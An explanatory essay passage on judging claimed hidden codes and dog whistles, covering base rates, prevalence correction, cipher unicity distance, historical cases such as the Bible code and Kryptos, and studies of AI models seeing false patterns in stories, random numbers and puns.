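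Real likelihood ratios are hard to find. De Kock and colleagues had experts judge whether a word was in-group language by asking themselves whether its use in a neutral setting would make them more inclined to think the speaker belonged to the community. In effect, the experts were judging whether the likelihood ratio was above 1, but not how far above, so a word that is slightly more common among incels can get the same label as one that only incels use.

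### What Silent Signals reveals about prevalence

Kruk and colleagues' dataset, Silent Signals, might seem to supply the missing base rate. GPT-4 kept 16,550 of 100,000 keyword matches as coded, so it is tempting to conclude that about 17% of the uses of dog whistle terms are coded. But the passages a detector keeps include false positives and leave out the coded passages it missed. Correcting for both gives:

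prevalence = share kept × precision / recall

Kruk and colleagues found a precision of 85.3% in their audit, which implies that about 14,100 of the 16,550 passages GPT-4 kept were really coded, or 14% of the sample. The true share must be higher, because the filter for consistent answers also removed some coded passages. It would be about 18% if recall was 80%, and about 28% if recall was 50%. The audit covered only the passages GPT-4 kept, so the recall is unknown.

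Precision had been about 96% in the small test, and a lower base rate could explain the fall to 85.3%. If half of the test sentences were coded, a precision of 95.7% (the figure for three runs) would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 22. With the same ratio, precision would be 85.3% if about 21% of the passages were coded, which is compatible with the estimates above. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was worse at some of the terms that were not in the test, which covered 13 dog whistles, while the dataset covers 298.

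The estimates also apply only to this unusual sample. The Reddit posts came from 45 controversial forums, including some for incels, conspiracy theorists and supporters of Donald Trump, where coded uses are presumably more common than on Reddit as a whole. Kruk and colleagues also left out some uses of terms that are very often innocent. They dropped "XX", "federal reserve", "based" and "single" from the congressional speeches after an initial look found no coded uses, and they reduced the number of Reddit passages with "based" or "single". Keeping all of these passages would have lowered the share. Every passage also had to contain a glossary term, so the share applies to keyword matches, not to posts in general.

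Unless GPT-4 missed more than about 70% of the coded passages, most of the matches in the sample were innocent, even though the researchers had chosen controversial forums and removed some of the most innocent terms. A match with a glossary is therefore weak evidence of a coded meaning by itself, and even weaker for a term such as "federal reserve" in a congressional speech, where the base rate of coded use is close to zero.

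### Choosing a reference class

A base rate is the rate within a particular group of cases, called a reference class. One post can belong to several classes, such as all posts on the platform, all posts in its forum and all posts by its author, and each may have a different rate. In *HateDay*, 1.7% of tweets from India were hateful, compared with 0.2% of those from Kenya.

The choice of population can reverse a verdict. If an 88 has a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability that it is coded is 2% where 1 account in 1,000 uses coded language, but 83% on a forum where 1 in 5 does. The likelihood ratio may also change. The number is a stronger clue on a forum whose innocent members know its coded meaning and avoid it, but hardly a clue on one for people born in 1988.

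A platform-wide rate can also hide changes that affect a small group. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, from the six months before and after Meta loosened its moderation. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta questioned the report's conclusions, but threats to these politicians could have risen steeply while hate speech across Facebook stayed level, because the comments they receive are a tiny part of what people see there.

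Narrow reference classes are more relevant but have less data. *HateDay*'s figure for Kenya is based on about 40 hateful tweets out of 20,000. A single author may have only a few posts.

Judging a member of a community by the community's base rate is also a form of guilt by association. The 45 forums in Silent Signals include GenderCynical, whose members criticise the anti-transgender posts of another forum on the list, GenderCritical. They often have to quote a code to criticise it, and a high base rate for the forum would count against them. De Kock and colleagues point out that extremist groups also use their in-group language to discuss harmless topics, so even a genuine extremist's use of it need not be hateful. Sasse and colleagues warn that a detector may disproportionately flag the language of minority communities, or expose codes that protect activists and marginalised people.

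Nationality is a particularly bad basis for suspicion. With the rates from *HateDay*, the same ambiguous sentence would start with about eight times the odds of being hateful if its author were Indian rather than Kenyan, only because of what other people had written. An author's own earlier posts are a fairer and usually more informative basis, because they show how that person uses words. Whichever group is used, its rate should be counted only once. If a forum's high rate of coded posts has already set the base rate, the fact that a post comes from that forum should not be counted again as a clue.

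People mostly ask chatbots about phrases that already seem suspicious to them, so the relevant base rate is the proportion of those phrases that are coded. This is probably higher than the proportion on the platform as a whole, but how much higher depends on who is asking. A moderator who has received several complaints about a post has better grounds for suspicion than someone who has just read a list of secret Nazi numbers and begun to notice them everywhere.

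### Correcting probabilities when prevalence changes

A classifier that learned from equal numbers of coded and innocent posts has a base rate of 50% built into its probabilities, and these will be too high wherever codes are rarer. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, explain how to correct them without retraining the classifier. With two classes, the correction is:

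corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the training base rate)

Suppose the classifier gives a post a 90% probability of being coded, which is odds of 9 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1. If 1% of posts are coded where the classifier is now used, the new base-rate odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%. If 0.1% are coded, the corrected probability is 0.9%. The correction lowers every probability but leaves the posts in the same order, so the detector becomes better calibrated but no better at telling coded posts from innocent ones.

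The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that coded and innocent posts each look the same as they did in training. This is doubtful for dog whistles. Ordinary Twitter is full of crude insults that a training set may lack, and coded posts change as users replace codes that outsiders have exposed.

The user must also know the new base rate. One standard way to estimate it works backwards from the share of posts that the detector flags, q, using its known error rates:

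p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If the invented detector flags 15.07% of the posts on a new platform, the estimated prevalence is about 0.1%. But if its false positive rate is 14.9% rather than 15%, the estimate is 0.24%, and if the rate is 15.1%, the estimate is negative. Nobody knows a false positive rate that precisely, so the method fails when codes are very rare. This is a practical problem, since Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to help measure the prevalence of rule-breaking content.

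Saerens and colleagues propose another method. It starts with the training base rate and corrects the probability of every item in the new collection. The average of the corrected probabilities becomes the new estimate of the base rate, and the process repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When the true share of one class was 20%, the method gave 21.4% on average, and when it was 10%, the method gave 14.7%. Working backwards from the flags gave less accurate estimates of 24.2% and 18.1%. At a true share of 10%, correcting the probabilities with the repeated method raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when the true share was used.

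The lowest share in that experiment was more than 30 times the rate of hateful tweets, and the method already overestimated that share by almost half. For rare codes there is little alternative to labelling a random sample by hand, and the sample has to be large, because at a prevalence of 0.1% even 10,000 posts contain only about 10 coded ones. Nobody chose the proportion of coded posts in a general-purpose language model's training data, so the formula lacks the training base rate it needs. Developers therefore have to check the model's probabilities against labelled posts from the place where people will use it.

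## Testing a claimed decoding

The letters of "coffee maker" add up to 88, a number neo-Nazis use as a code, if A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on. The phrase is clearly innocent, but someone who found the same sum in a politician's slogan might present it as a discovery. The sum would be worthless as evidence because the interpreter was free to choose the rule. If the total had not been 88, they could have counted backwards from Z, left out the vowels or looked for 18, which neo-Nazis use for Adolf Hitler's initials. Some rule of this kind will produce a Nazi number from almost any slogan, innocent or not, so finding such a number has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

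### Matches by chance

Suppose someone searches a video for 200 candidate symbols, each with a 2% chance of appearing by accident. A video with no hidden message will contain 200 × 0.02 = 4 of them on average. If the symbols appear independently, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and about 5% of such videos will contain eight or more.

An interpreter can easily test 200 candidates without noticing, because ten ways of turning a phrase into a number and 20 numbers worth finding give 200 combinations. To keep the chance of any accidental match down to 2%, each candidate would need only about a 0.01% chance of matching by accident. If the interpreter reports four matches and leaves out the 196 failures, readers can't correct for the number of candidates tested.

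### The Bible code

In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published what looked like statistical proof of a hidden code in the Hebrew text of Genesis. They searched for words spelled by equally spaced letters, such as every 50th letter. Any long text contains many such words. *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) shows "mail" and "bombs" close together in the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with mail bombs. The 1994 paper therefore made a more specific claim, that the names of famous rabbis who lived long after Genesis was written appeared unusually close to their dates of birth or death. It compared the correct pairing of 32 rabbis and their dates with random pairings, and estimated the probability of getting such a good result by chance at 1 in 60,000.

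A fairly mechanical rule determined which rabbis were taken from an encyclopedia, but not which of their names were used. A famous rabbi may have several nicknames, acronyms and spellings, and the 1994 list included far fewer than half of those available. McKay and colleagues made a rival list for the same rabbis by keeping 83 of the names, dropping 20 and adding 29. With it, they got a one-in-a-million result from the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, and nothing remarkable from Genesis. A Bible scholar who examined both lists found no essential difference in quality.

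This proved that the choice of names gave enough freedom to produce the result, but not that anyone had exploited it. McKay and colleagues therefore changed the original experiment in many small ways that should not have mattered if the code was real. Most changes weakened the result. For example, there are at least eight ways to write a Hebrew date. The experiment used three, and each did very well on at least one of its two lists of rabbis. None of the other five did better than about 1 in 20 on either list. Removing four of the 32 rabbis weakened the result from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

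Witztum replied that rules had governed the choice of names and that the *War and Peace* list broke them. But the scholar credited with choosing the names set out most of these rules only nine or ten years later, so they may have been rationalisations of choices already made. New data would have been a better defence, but the original researchers had refused when the statistician Persi Diaconis asked for a third sample of rabbis before publication. McKay and colleagues found no trace of a code in any of their own experiments. They do not say how the bias arose. It need not have been deliberate, since a scholar choosing among many acceptable spellings could unknowingly favour the successful ones.

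### When only one solution is possible

The American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman studied similar claims that ciphers in Shakespeare's plays named Francis Bacon as the real author. They accepted a solution as valid only if the decoded text made sense and the rule was definite, was applied consistently and led to only one answer.

*A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* explains that, to meet the first condition, the decoded text must be grammatical and meaningful, but doesn't have to be true. This excludes "Pain is a brown Sunday". The paper gives *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a book printed in 1499, as an example that passes. The first letters of its 38 chapters spell a Latin sentence saying that Brother Francesco Colonna loved Polia madly. The interpreter doesn't have to skip, rearrange or respell anything.

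A message must also be long enough to rule out other solutions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how to estimate the necessary length, called the unicity distance. Take a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, so choosing one takes about 88 bits, or 88 yes-or-no choices. English, meanwhile, is highly predictable. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because its neighbours help a reader guess it. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy of English. Each extra letter of the message therefore eliminates about eight in nine of the wrong keys that had produced sensible English up to that point. The unicity distance is:

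bits in the key / redundancy per letter = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

By this estimate, more than a trillion keys would turn a 15-letter message into sensible English, although many of them differ only in letters that the message does not contain. For a 40-letter message, the chance that even one wrong key would do this is about one in a trillion.

An interpreter's free choices count as part of the key. Choosing among nine letters at every position adds about 3.2 bits to the key per letter. This cancels the redundancy of English, so no message is long enough to have a single solution. Rearranging letters or correcting the spelling wherever convenient has a similar effect.

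The Zodiac Killer, an unidentified murderer, sent both long and short ciphers to newspapers in 1969 and 1970. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) argues that its solution is right because it has no forced words, follows a methodical rule and is much longer than the unicity distance for that type of cipher. The argument from length rules out other readings under the same cipher system, but not under a different one. Two other Zodiac messages have only 13 and 32 characters. In Discover's *How Mathematicians Cracked the Zodiac Killer’s Cipher*, Blake, who helped solve the 340-character cipher, doubts a claimed solution to them because both are too short to have a unique one. The 32-character message is longer than the unicity distance of 28 characters for simple substitution, but the killer's known ciphers used several symbols for the same letter, which makes the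 key larger and raises that distance.

### Kryptos and the ciphers of 2026

Kryptos, a copper sculpture by Jim Sanborn, has stood at CIA headquarters since 1990 and carries four encrypted passages. Codebreakers solved three in the 1990s but not the fourth, a 97-character passage known as K4, as Scientific American's *How the World’s Most Famous Code Was Cracked* recounts. In 2025, two journalists found K4's plaintext among Sanborn's papers without breaking the cipher, and they have not published the text, according to Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione* (2026).

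Many people have brought Sanborn solutions they found with chatbots. Gizmodo quotes him as saying they are "totally convinced that they cracked Kryptos during breakfast". He said that AI seemed to be telling every one of them that it was 99.99% sure. Such confidence cannot be calibrated, because at most one solution to a passage can be right. If 1,000 people each submit a different answer, their average confidence should be no higher than 0.1%.

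Sanborn has revealed that parts of K4 decode to "Berlin", "clock" and "northeast". A solver who designs a rule to produce those words cannot then count them as confirmation. A website now offers an independent check of any guess for a dollar. The investment firm Paradigm bought the solution and had Sanborn type it into a computer that stored only a digital fingerprint of the text, so the site can check guesses without anyone at the firm knowing the answer. Paradigm's *Project Kryptos*, published in June 2026, reported a surge in AI-assisted attempts, none of them successful.

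People have nevertheless used AI to solve many real ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report, describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Church then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result. Tomokiyo said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

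One of the strongest cases involves five messages that a German agent, Walter Koehler, sent from the United States in 1944. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) reports that Eren Bozbulut, a security researcher working with several AI models, traced the key to passages in a Dutch prayer book from 1893 and used it to decode all five messages. If Bozbulut had forced a false rule onto one message, there would be no reason to expect the same book to work for the other four.

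Another solution gives enough detail to estimate how much freedom the solver had. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes asking an Anthropic model to solve an old cipher of its choice. The model picked two lines of 32 numbers by the seventeenth-century Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart, printed after a series of 32 petitions. The first number in a line gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number gives the position of a word in the second petition, and so on. The first letters of these words spell out a rhyming prayer for King Charles II, whom Urquhart supported. One position works only if a two-word Latin phrase counts as a single word.

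English has 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so 64 letters provide about 205 bits of evidence that the decoding is not an accident. The model tried several approaches first, but even a million failed rules would reduce that evidence by only 20 bits. A rule that produced only two letters would provide 6.4 bits, which about 90 attempts would cancel.

The model then adapted the rule from petitions to pages and read a second Urquhart cipher, of 285 numbers. The rule needed an exception, because from the 159th number onwards each number refers to the page before the expected one. Specifying the position and direction of such a shift takes about 9 bits, but the shift makes the remaining 127 letters readable, which is worth about 400 bits. An exception in the Bible code might produce only a single name. The model also left nine letters, "CONERTHTO", unread. A commenter on Schneier on Security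 (2026) proposed that "Conerth" was a variant of a family name, but forced readings like this make a solution less credible.

Another commenter checked the difficult passage against scans of a printed copy from 1652 and got the same nine unreadable letters. In November a commenter signing as David Oranchak, one of the solvers of the long Zodiac cipher, wrote that both solutions appeared correct, but asked where the ciphers could be found in early copies of the books.

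Schneier (2026) observes in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. This searching can solve a cipher that people have neglected for centuries, provided the test for a correct solution is strict. Because a model will try more rules than a person would have the patience for, it is also more likely to find a false match when the test is loose.

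### A checking procedure

The same precautions apply to a claim that a slogan, a price or a video contains a hidden message:

1. Fix the rule first. Write down what will count as a match, including spelling and any permitted exceptions, and then apply the rule to material that played no part in finding it.
2. Apply the rule to comparison texts, such as slogans from rival parties or videos by unrelated people. They should be similar in length and subject, since longer texts contain more accidental matches.
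3. Count all attempts, including rules that failed and material that contained nothing. This includes attempts by the model, which may have tried and dropped many readings before answering.
4. Compare the result with the innocent explanation. Ask how often a match would appear if nobody had put it there, or if it had an ordinary purpose.

Suppose a user notices that the letters of one campaign slogan add up to 88 and suspects a pattern. The user fixes the rule and applies it to the campaign's 50 other slogans, leaving out the original because it suggested the rule. If 2% of comparable slogans from other campaigns add up to 88, we would expect one match among the 50 by chance, but ten would be very hard to explain that way. Even ten matches might have an innocent cause, such as a candidate's name that adds up to 88 and appears in all of them.

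A user who pastes a single sentence into a chatbot may have no other text on which to test the decoding. The model can still ask how the user found the pattern and what else they tried. If the user can't say, the model should treat the match as weak evidence, however striking it looks. The model also has to resist its tendency to find patterns when asked to look for them.

### Codes without a key

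This procedure works less well for dog whistles, because they usually have no key. Replacing each 8 in 88 with the eighth letter gives only HH, which could stand for Hubert Humphrey as easily as "Heil Hitler". Two letters are too few for a unique solution, so 88 would fail the test for a cipher. It means "Heil Hitler" because neo-Nazis agreed on that meaning and use it that way. The dog whistle "cosmopolitan" has no substitution rule to test. Failing the cipher test therefore shows only that the text alone can't establish the coded meaning.

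With a suspected dog whistle, we also have to establish first whether there is any hidden message. Urquhart's rows of numbers were plainly a cipher, and only their meaning was in question.

Without a key, a claimed decoding has to be tested against outside evidence, as sometimes happens with real ciphers. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) describes an encrypted paragraph in a 1574 letter that may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher after finding a 1578 letter with the decipherment written in the margin. For a dog whistle, the nearest equivalent is an insider explaining the code, for example in a leaked chat or a former member's testimony. A glossary entry is good evidence if it is based on sources like these, but an entry based on an outsider's decoding adds no support for that decoding, however many articles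 repeat it.

Researchers can also test a claimed decoding against patterns of use. If a community uses an expression as a code, several members should use it independently, and others should respond to the hidden meaning. The expression should also be more common there than its innocent uses would predict. To test whether 88 is a neo-Nazi code on a particular forum, a researcher could compare the number of usernames ending in 87, 88 and 89. Birth years should produce similar numbers of all three, so an excess of 88s on that forum but not on others would suggest a special meaning there. It would not prove a hostile one, because 88 is a lucky number in Chinese culture and a piano has 88 keys. The researcher would also need to check whether the extra 88s appeared alongside other neo-Nazi signals.

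Researchers who read thousands of posts can find a few that seem to confirm almost any suspected code, so they need to decide beforehand which posts to examine and what will count as coded use. A new code used by only a handful of people may leave too few examples for such a test.

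## Why models find codes that are not there

People often see a hidden message before they have checked for one, and AI models do too. The human tendency is called apophenia. In *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) showed people grainy pictures. Half contained a faint image, such as a chair, a boat or Saturn, and the rest contained only random dots. People found 95% of the real images. According to Kellogg School of Management (2008), participants whom the researchers had first made to feel a loss of control also reported seeing images in 43% of the pictures that contained only dots.

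Whitson and Galinsky's conclusion that people see more false patterns when they lack control now looks doubtful. *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) reports seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs and similar measures that found no such effect. It also reports a reanalysis of earlier studies that found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

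Whitson and Galinsky also used stories. Mind Hacks' *Feeling out of control sparks magical thinking* (2008) describes one in which the owners of three construction companies stay at a bed and breakfast on the same weekend, and afterwards all three companies raise their prices. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this story to people and to nine AI models. Eight of the nine models inferred a stronger connection than people did.

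### Connecting ambiguous events

Mai and colleagues recruited 100 people for each of three tasks and ran each model 100 times per task. The task most like decoding a message used two stories. In the bed-and-breakfast story, the reader owns shares in one of the companies and profits from the higher prices. In the other, the reader notices a burst of emails between their boss and a coworker the day before a meeting about a promotion, and then doesn't get the promotion. Readers rated how strongly the events were connected, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), where 4 meant "uncertain" and 6 meant "very likely".

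The other two tasks tested whether readers mistake more evidence for better evidence. In one, they read 39 statements about the behaviour of animals in two groups. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group had 9 and 4, so the proportions were the same. Readers then chose a teammate from one of the groups. The other, an investment task, had the same design, with 24 reports about one company and 12 about another.

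| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the less reported company | Connection between events (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |

The choices in the first two columns are hard to interpret. A slight preference for the larger group is reasonable, because more evidence supports its good record, but Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the neutral result. A reader who initially considered every rate of good behaviour equally likely for each group should expect 67.9% good deeds from the larger group and 66.7% from the smaller one. Running one model 100 times is also more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people, so a slight preference can produce a nearly unanimous result.

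A control test gives better evidence of a mistake. Mai and colleagues made the larger group's record slightly worse than the smaller group's, at 67% good deeds against 69%, and did much the same with the companies. Four models took both tests and still favoured the larger side in seven of eight results. When the two sides had equal numbers of statements, the models mostly chose the one with the better record. They could compare proportions, but the amount of evidence distorted the comparison. A model with this weakness might give too much weight to a long list of weak clues.

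For the stories, Mai and colleagues wrote one version with evidence against a connection and another with direct evidence for it. In the first, the promotion decision came before the emails and the pricing decisions came before the owners' visits. In the second, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed on the price increases during their stay. These are the average ratings:

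| | Evidence against | Ambiguous | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models' ratings changed with the evidence, so the models were not simply rating everything as connected. But GPT-5.2 rated a suspicious coincidence almost as highly as a documented agreement. Its rating for the ambiguous stories was 83% of the way from its rating for contrary evidence to its rating for direct evidence, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5.

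### Whether a high rating is a mistake

Mai and colleagues count any average rating significantly above 4 as an illusion, because the stories do not establish a connection. But an unproven connection can still be probable. If the owners of three competing companies stay at the same bed and breakfast and all three then raise their prices sharply, price-fixing is a reasonable suspicion, and someone who thought it 70% likely would not be under an illusion. The test also can't measure calibration, because the events are fictional and there is no outcome to check the ratings against.

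Readers also know that writers usually mention details for a reason. An email surge in a two-paragraph story is more likely to matter than one in a real office, where people email each other all day. A model that reads the story as a story might give its emails a high suspicion rating but rate similar real emails lower.

Two stories is also a small sample, so Mai and colleagues gave four of the models eight more. The averages across all ten ranged from 4.54 for Qwen2.5 to 6.17 for GPT-5.2. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of the original pair, or on the models having read about the bed and breakfast in training. But people did not rate the new stories, so there is no human average to compare with. The new stories also have similar plots, in which somebody talks to a person with influence shortly before a decision, so they are weak evidence of how a model would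 treat a number in a username.

The comparison with people is more informative than the comparison with 4. People and models read the same two stories, and most of the models reported a stronger connection than people did. This could mean that most of the models were overconfident or that people were too cautious, and the study does not show which. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025.

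Asking the models to think step by step reduced the difference, but their average rating, about 4.8, was still 11% above people's. Three small open models received a more specific reminder to outline other plausible explanations, weigh the evidence for and against, avoid overconfidence and acknowledge uncertainty. This had a larger effect, lowering Llama's rating from 5.94 to 4.90, Gemma's from 5.12 to 3.80 and DeepSeek's from 4.14 to 3.44.

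Two of those ratings were below "uncertain", so the reminder may make models more sceptical of everything. To rule that out, researchers would have to add the reminder to the stories with direct evidence and see whether the ratings stayed high. The reminders for the other two tasks are less interesting because they included a worked example and the instruction that only proportions mattered.

Mai and colleagues also examined the same three models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that researchers can try to interpret. With the reminder, features related to analysing evidence became more active, and features related to the details of the story became less active. When the researchers left out the reminder and instead adjusted the ten features that had changed most, Llama's rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48. Adjusting ten random features lowered it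 only to 5.31. The models could apparently consider other explanations to some extent, but an ordinary question did not prompt them to do so.

### Patterns in random numbers

Tests that use random numbers have a right answer to check against. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to explain the regularity in 724 short number series, including 100 that were random. The models explained every simple arithmetic series correctly. For the random series, they usually invented a rule that did not fit the numbers, and on average only 26.8% of their answers were acceptable.

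OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came up with the most imaginative rules, relating the numbers to atomic numbers, football players, piano keys, tarot cards, the Bible and telephone country codes. With so many systems to choose from, a model can keep trying rules, just as an interpreter can until a slogan adds up to 88. But many of the models' rules didn't fit even the five numbers in the question.

o3 called 28 of the 100 random series random and proposed a pattern for the other 72. The researchers then told o3 how each series had been generated and had it judge the answers. It rejected 48 of its own 72 patterns. A separate check by the same model can therefore catch many false patterns, although knowing that a series was random made the judge's task easier. A user who asks about a suspicious post can't tell the model how the post was produced.

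### Explaining jokes that are not there

A pun, like a dog whistle, carries two meanings in one expression, but it is easier to test because changing a single word can remove the second meaning. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) replaced the key word in each of 200 puns in four ways. One original, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", plays on "drag on". The altered versions, none of which works as a pun, ended in "wyvern" (a similar creature), "prolong" (similar in meaning to "drag on"), "brag gone" (similar in sound) and "tick" (a random word).

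Seven models judged whether sentences contained a pun. Their average accuracy was above 83% on existing collections of puns and ordinary sentences, but about 50 points lower on puns that had been altered so that they no longer worked. GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the altered versions with a similar sound and 59% of those with a similar meaning to the second sense. The models rejected at least about 80% of a set of random sentences, so they were reacting to sentences that looked like puns rather than calling everything a pun.

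The models also mistook sentences for puns when the wording followed a familiar template. "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest" follows one such template. In one standard test set, 171 of the 173 sentences with these templates were puns, so a model could label them correctly without understanding the joke. When Zangari and Marcuzzo built a new set in which half the sentences with these templates were not puns, the models' precision fell by 15 to 21 points. A detector can make the same mistake with codes, for example by flagging an ordinary 88 because it appears in the kind of post that often contains a coded one.

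The models also explained puns that were not there, naming the word with the double meaning, the word it was supposed to suggest and the two senses. Five native English speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80 answers, the sentence did not support one of the meanings in the explanation. In 50, the two words did not sound or look enough alike to make a pun. Only nine contained a wrong definition, so most of these explanations defined the words correctly but were wrong about how they worked in the sentence.

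Explanations of codes can fail in the same way. A model may give a correct history of 88 as a neo-Nazi code and then conclude, without evidence, that the 88 in a particular username has that meaning. The accurate history can make the unsupported conclusion more persuasive, especially to someone who checks the history and finds it true.

The pun results also show roughly how much evidence a model's "yes" provides. GPT-4o accepted 67% of the altered puns with a similar sound. Even if it had accepted every real pun, it would have said "yes" to real puns only about 1.5 times as often as to these imitations. Its answer is therefore weak evidence when the alternative is a close imitation, and a fluent explanation doesn't make that evidence much stronger.

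Some of the models' errors may be more reasonable than they look. Someone who reads "Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone" may guess that the writer has garbled a pun and mentally correct it. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models do something similar. They also admit that some altered sentences may contain accidental puns. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, correcting a text towards a familiar pattern is dangerous when detecting hidden meanings, because the model can mistake a phrase that merely resembles a dog whistle for a real one.

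Requiring the models to explain each pun by naming the two words behind it raised their precision on the sentences with familiar templates by 9.8%. Letting them reason freely before answering did not significantly improve results further on Zangari and Marcuzzo's new puns. Naming the words gives a model, and anyone reading its answer, something definite to check. For a suspected dog whistle, the model could similarly name the expression, the community that uses it as a code and the evidence that this post uses it that way.

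### When reasoning goes too far

A similar choice about how much a model should reason arises in detecting implicit hate speech. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that step-by-step reasoning significantly improves results on datasets of subtle abuse. In its example, a model is given the sentence "He's one of those people", reasons that the phrase refers to a minority group and implies that its members are undesirable, and concludes that the sentence is hate speech.

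But the sentence by itself doesn't mention a minority. It could be about people who clap when a plane lands. The model assumed that the insult was aimed at a minority and condemned the sentence on that basis. This reading may be correct for a post in a hate speech dataset, where there is a good chance that "those people" are a minority, but it would be a poor reading of the same sentence in an ordinary conversation.

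Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, mention "the over-reasoning commonly seen in LLMs" but do not measure it, and their results are mixed. Their system sends comments with an obvious meaning to a small, fast classifier and uses heavier methods only for difficult ones. They also tested the obvious comments on a procedure in which a large language model infers the missing context. The extra reasoning raised accuracy on three of the four datasets, in one case from 81.6% to 88.8%, but lowered it on the fourth from 89.8% to 76.3%. It also took far longer.

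The same procedure did worse on comments that allude to a particular group or event. On all four datasets, it was 2 to 22 points less accurate than a method in which a language model first explained the allusion and a smaller model then classified the comment. Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning without the relevant facts often leads to invented ones. But accuracy counts missed hate and false alarms together, so these figures do not show how many of the additional errors came from seeing codes that were not there.

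When a model reasons about a comment, it can also invent an innocent context. One comment in their data, "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", is labeled "hate" because it alludes to the persecution of a minority. The system assumed a harmless setting and missed the threat. But a harmless setting is the more natural guess from that sentence alone, so a detector that learned to catch it would probably also flag some innocent comments about real holiday camps.

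Background information can also mislead a detector. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a classifier with and without context written by a language model. With the context, the classifier wrongly flagged 187 harmless posts (4.4%) that it had judged correctly without it. One post warned that becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, ruins people's lives. The added text associated groypers with hateful ideologies, and the classifier then treated the warning as hateful.

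Adding the context also caused the classifier to miss 158 hateful posts that it had previously caught, often because a long description surrounded an openly hateful remark. Context helps when it shows how this writer is using the word, but a paragraph about what groypers believe has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would be the same whether the writer was recruiting for them or warning against them.

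### Questions that assume a code

The question "What is the hidden meaning of this phrase?" presupposes that there is one, so a model that answers it as asked has to find something. Asking "Does this phrase have a hidden meaning?" at least lets the model answer no.

The number experiment suggests that a leading question can prompt models to find patterns where there are none. When asked to "explain the regularity" in each series, models called only 12.8% of the random series random. Ishikawa and colleagues then added a sentence saying that the model could answer "random" if it found no significant regularity, and the share rose to 75.8%. The numbers had not changed, so most of the invented patterns had depended on the wording of the prompt.

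When allowed to answer "random", the models still explained all the arithmetic series and almost all the geometric ones. The option helped less when random numbers looked more orderly. If the numbers happened to increase from one term to the next, the models called them random only 36.4% of the time. The new wording also had little effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which called 30% of the ordinary random series random, up from 17%. Letting a model say there is no pattern is therefore an easy improvement but not a complete solution, particularly for messages that already look suspicious.

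An invented example shows why the wording of the question matters for calibration. Suppose people ask a model whether each of 1,000 phrases is coded, and 100 of them are. With a neutral question, the model identifies 60 of the coded phrases and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 innocent ones. With a leading question, it identifies 90 of the coded phrases but wrongly flags 360 innocent ones, so the share of its positive answers that are correct falls from 57% to 20%. If the model expresses the same confidence in its positive answers in both cases, it must be miscalibrated in at least one.

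One remedy is to find out what a phrase refers to before asking whether it is hostile. Wang and colleagues did this by asking a model to explain the allusions in comments. They avoided suggesting whether a comment was hateful so that they would not bias the next step, but they did not measure how much this helped.

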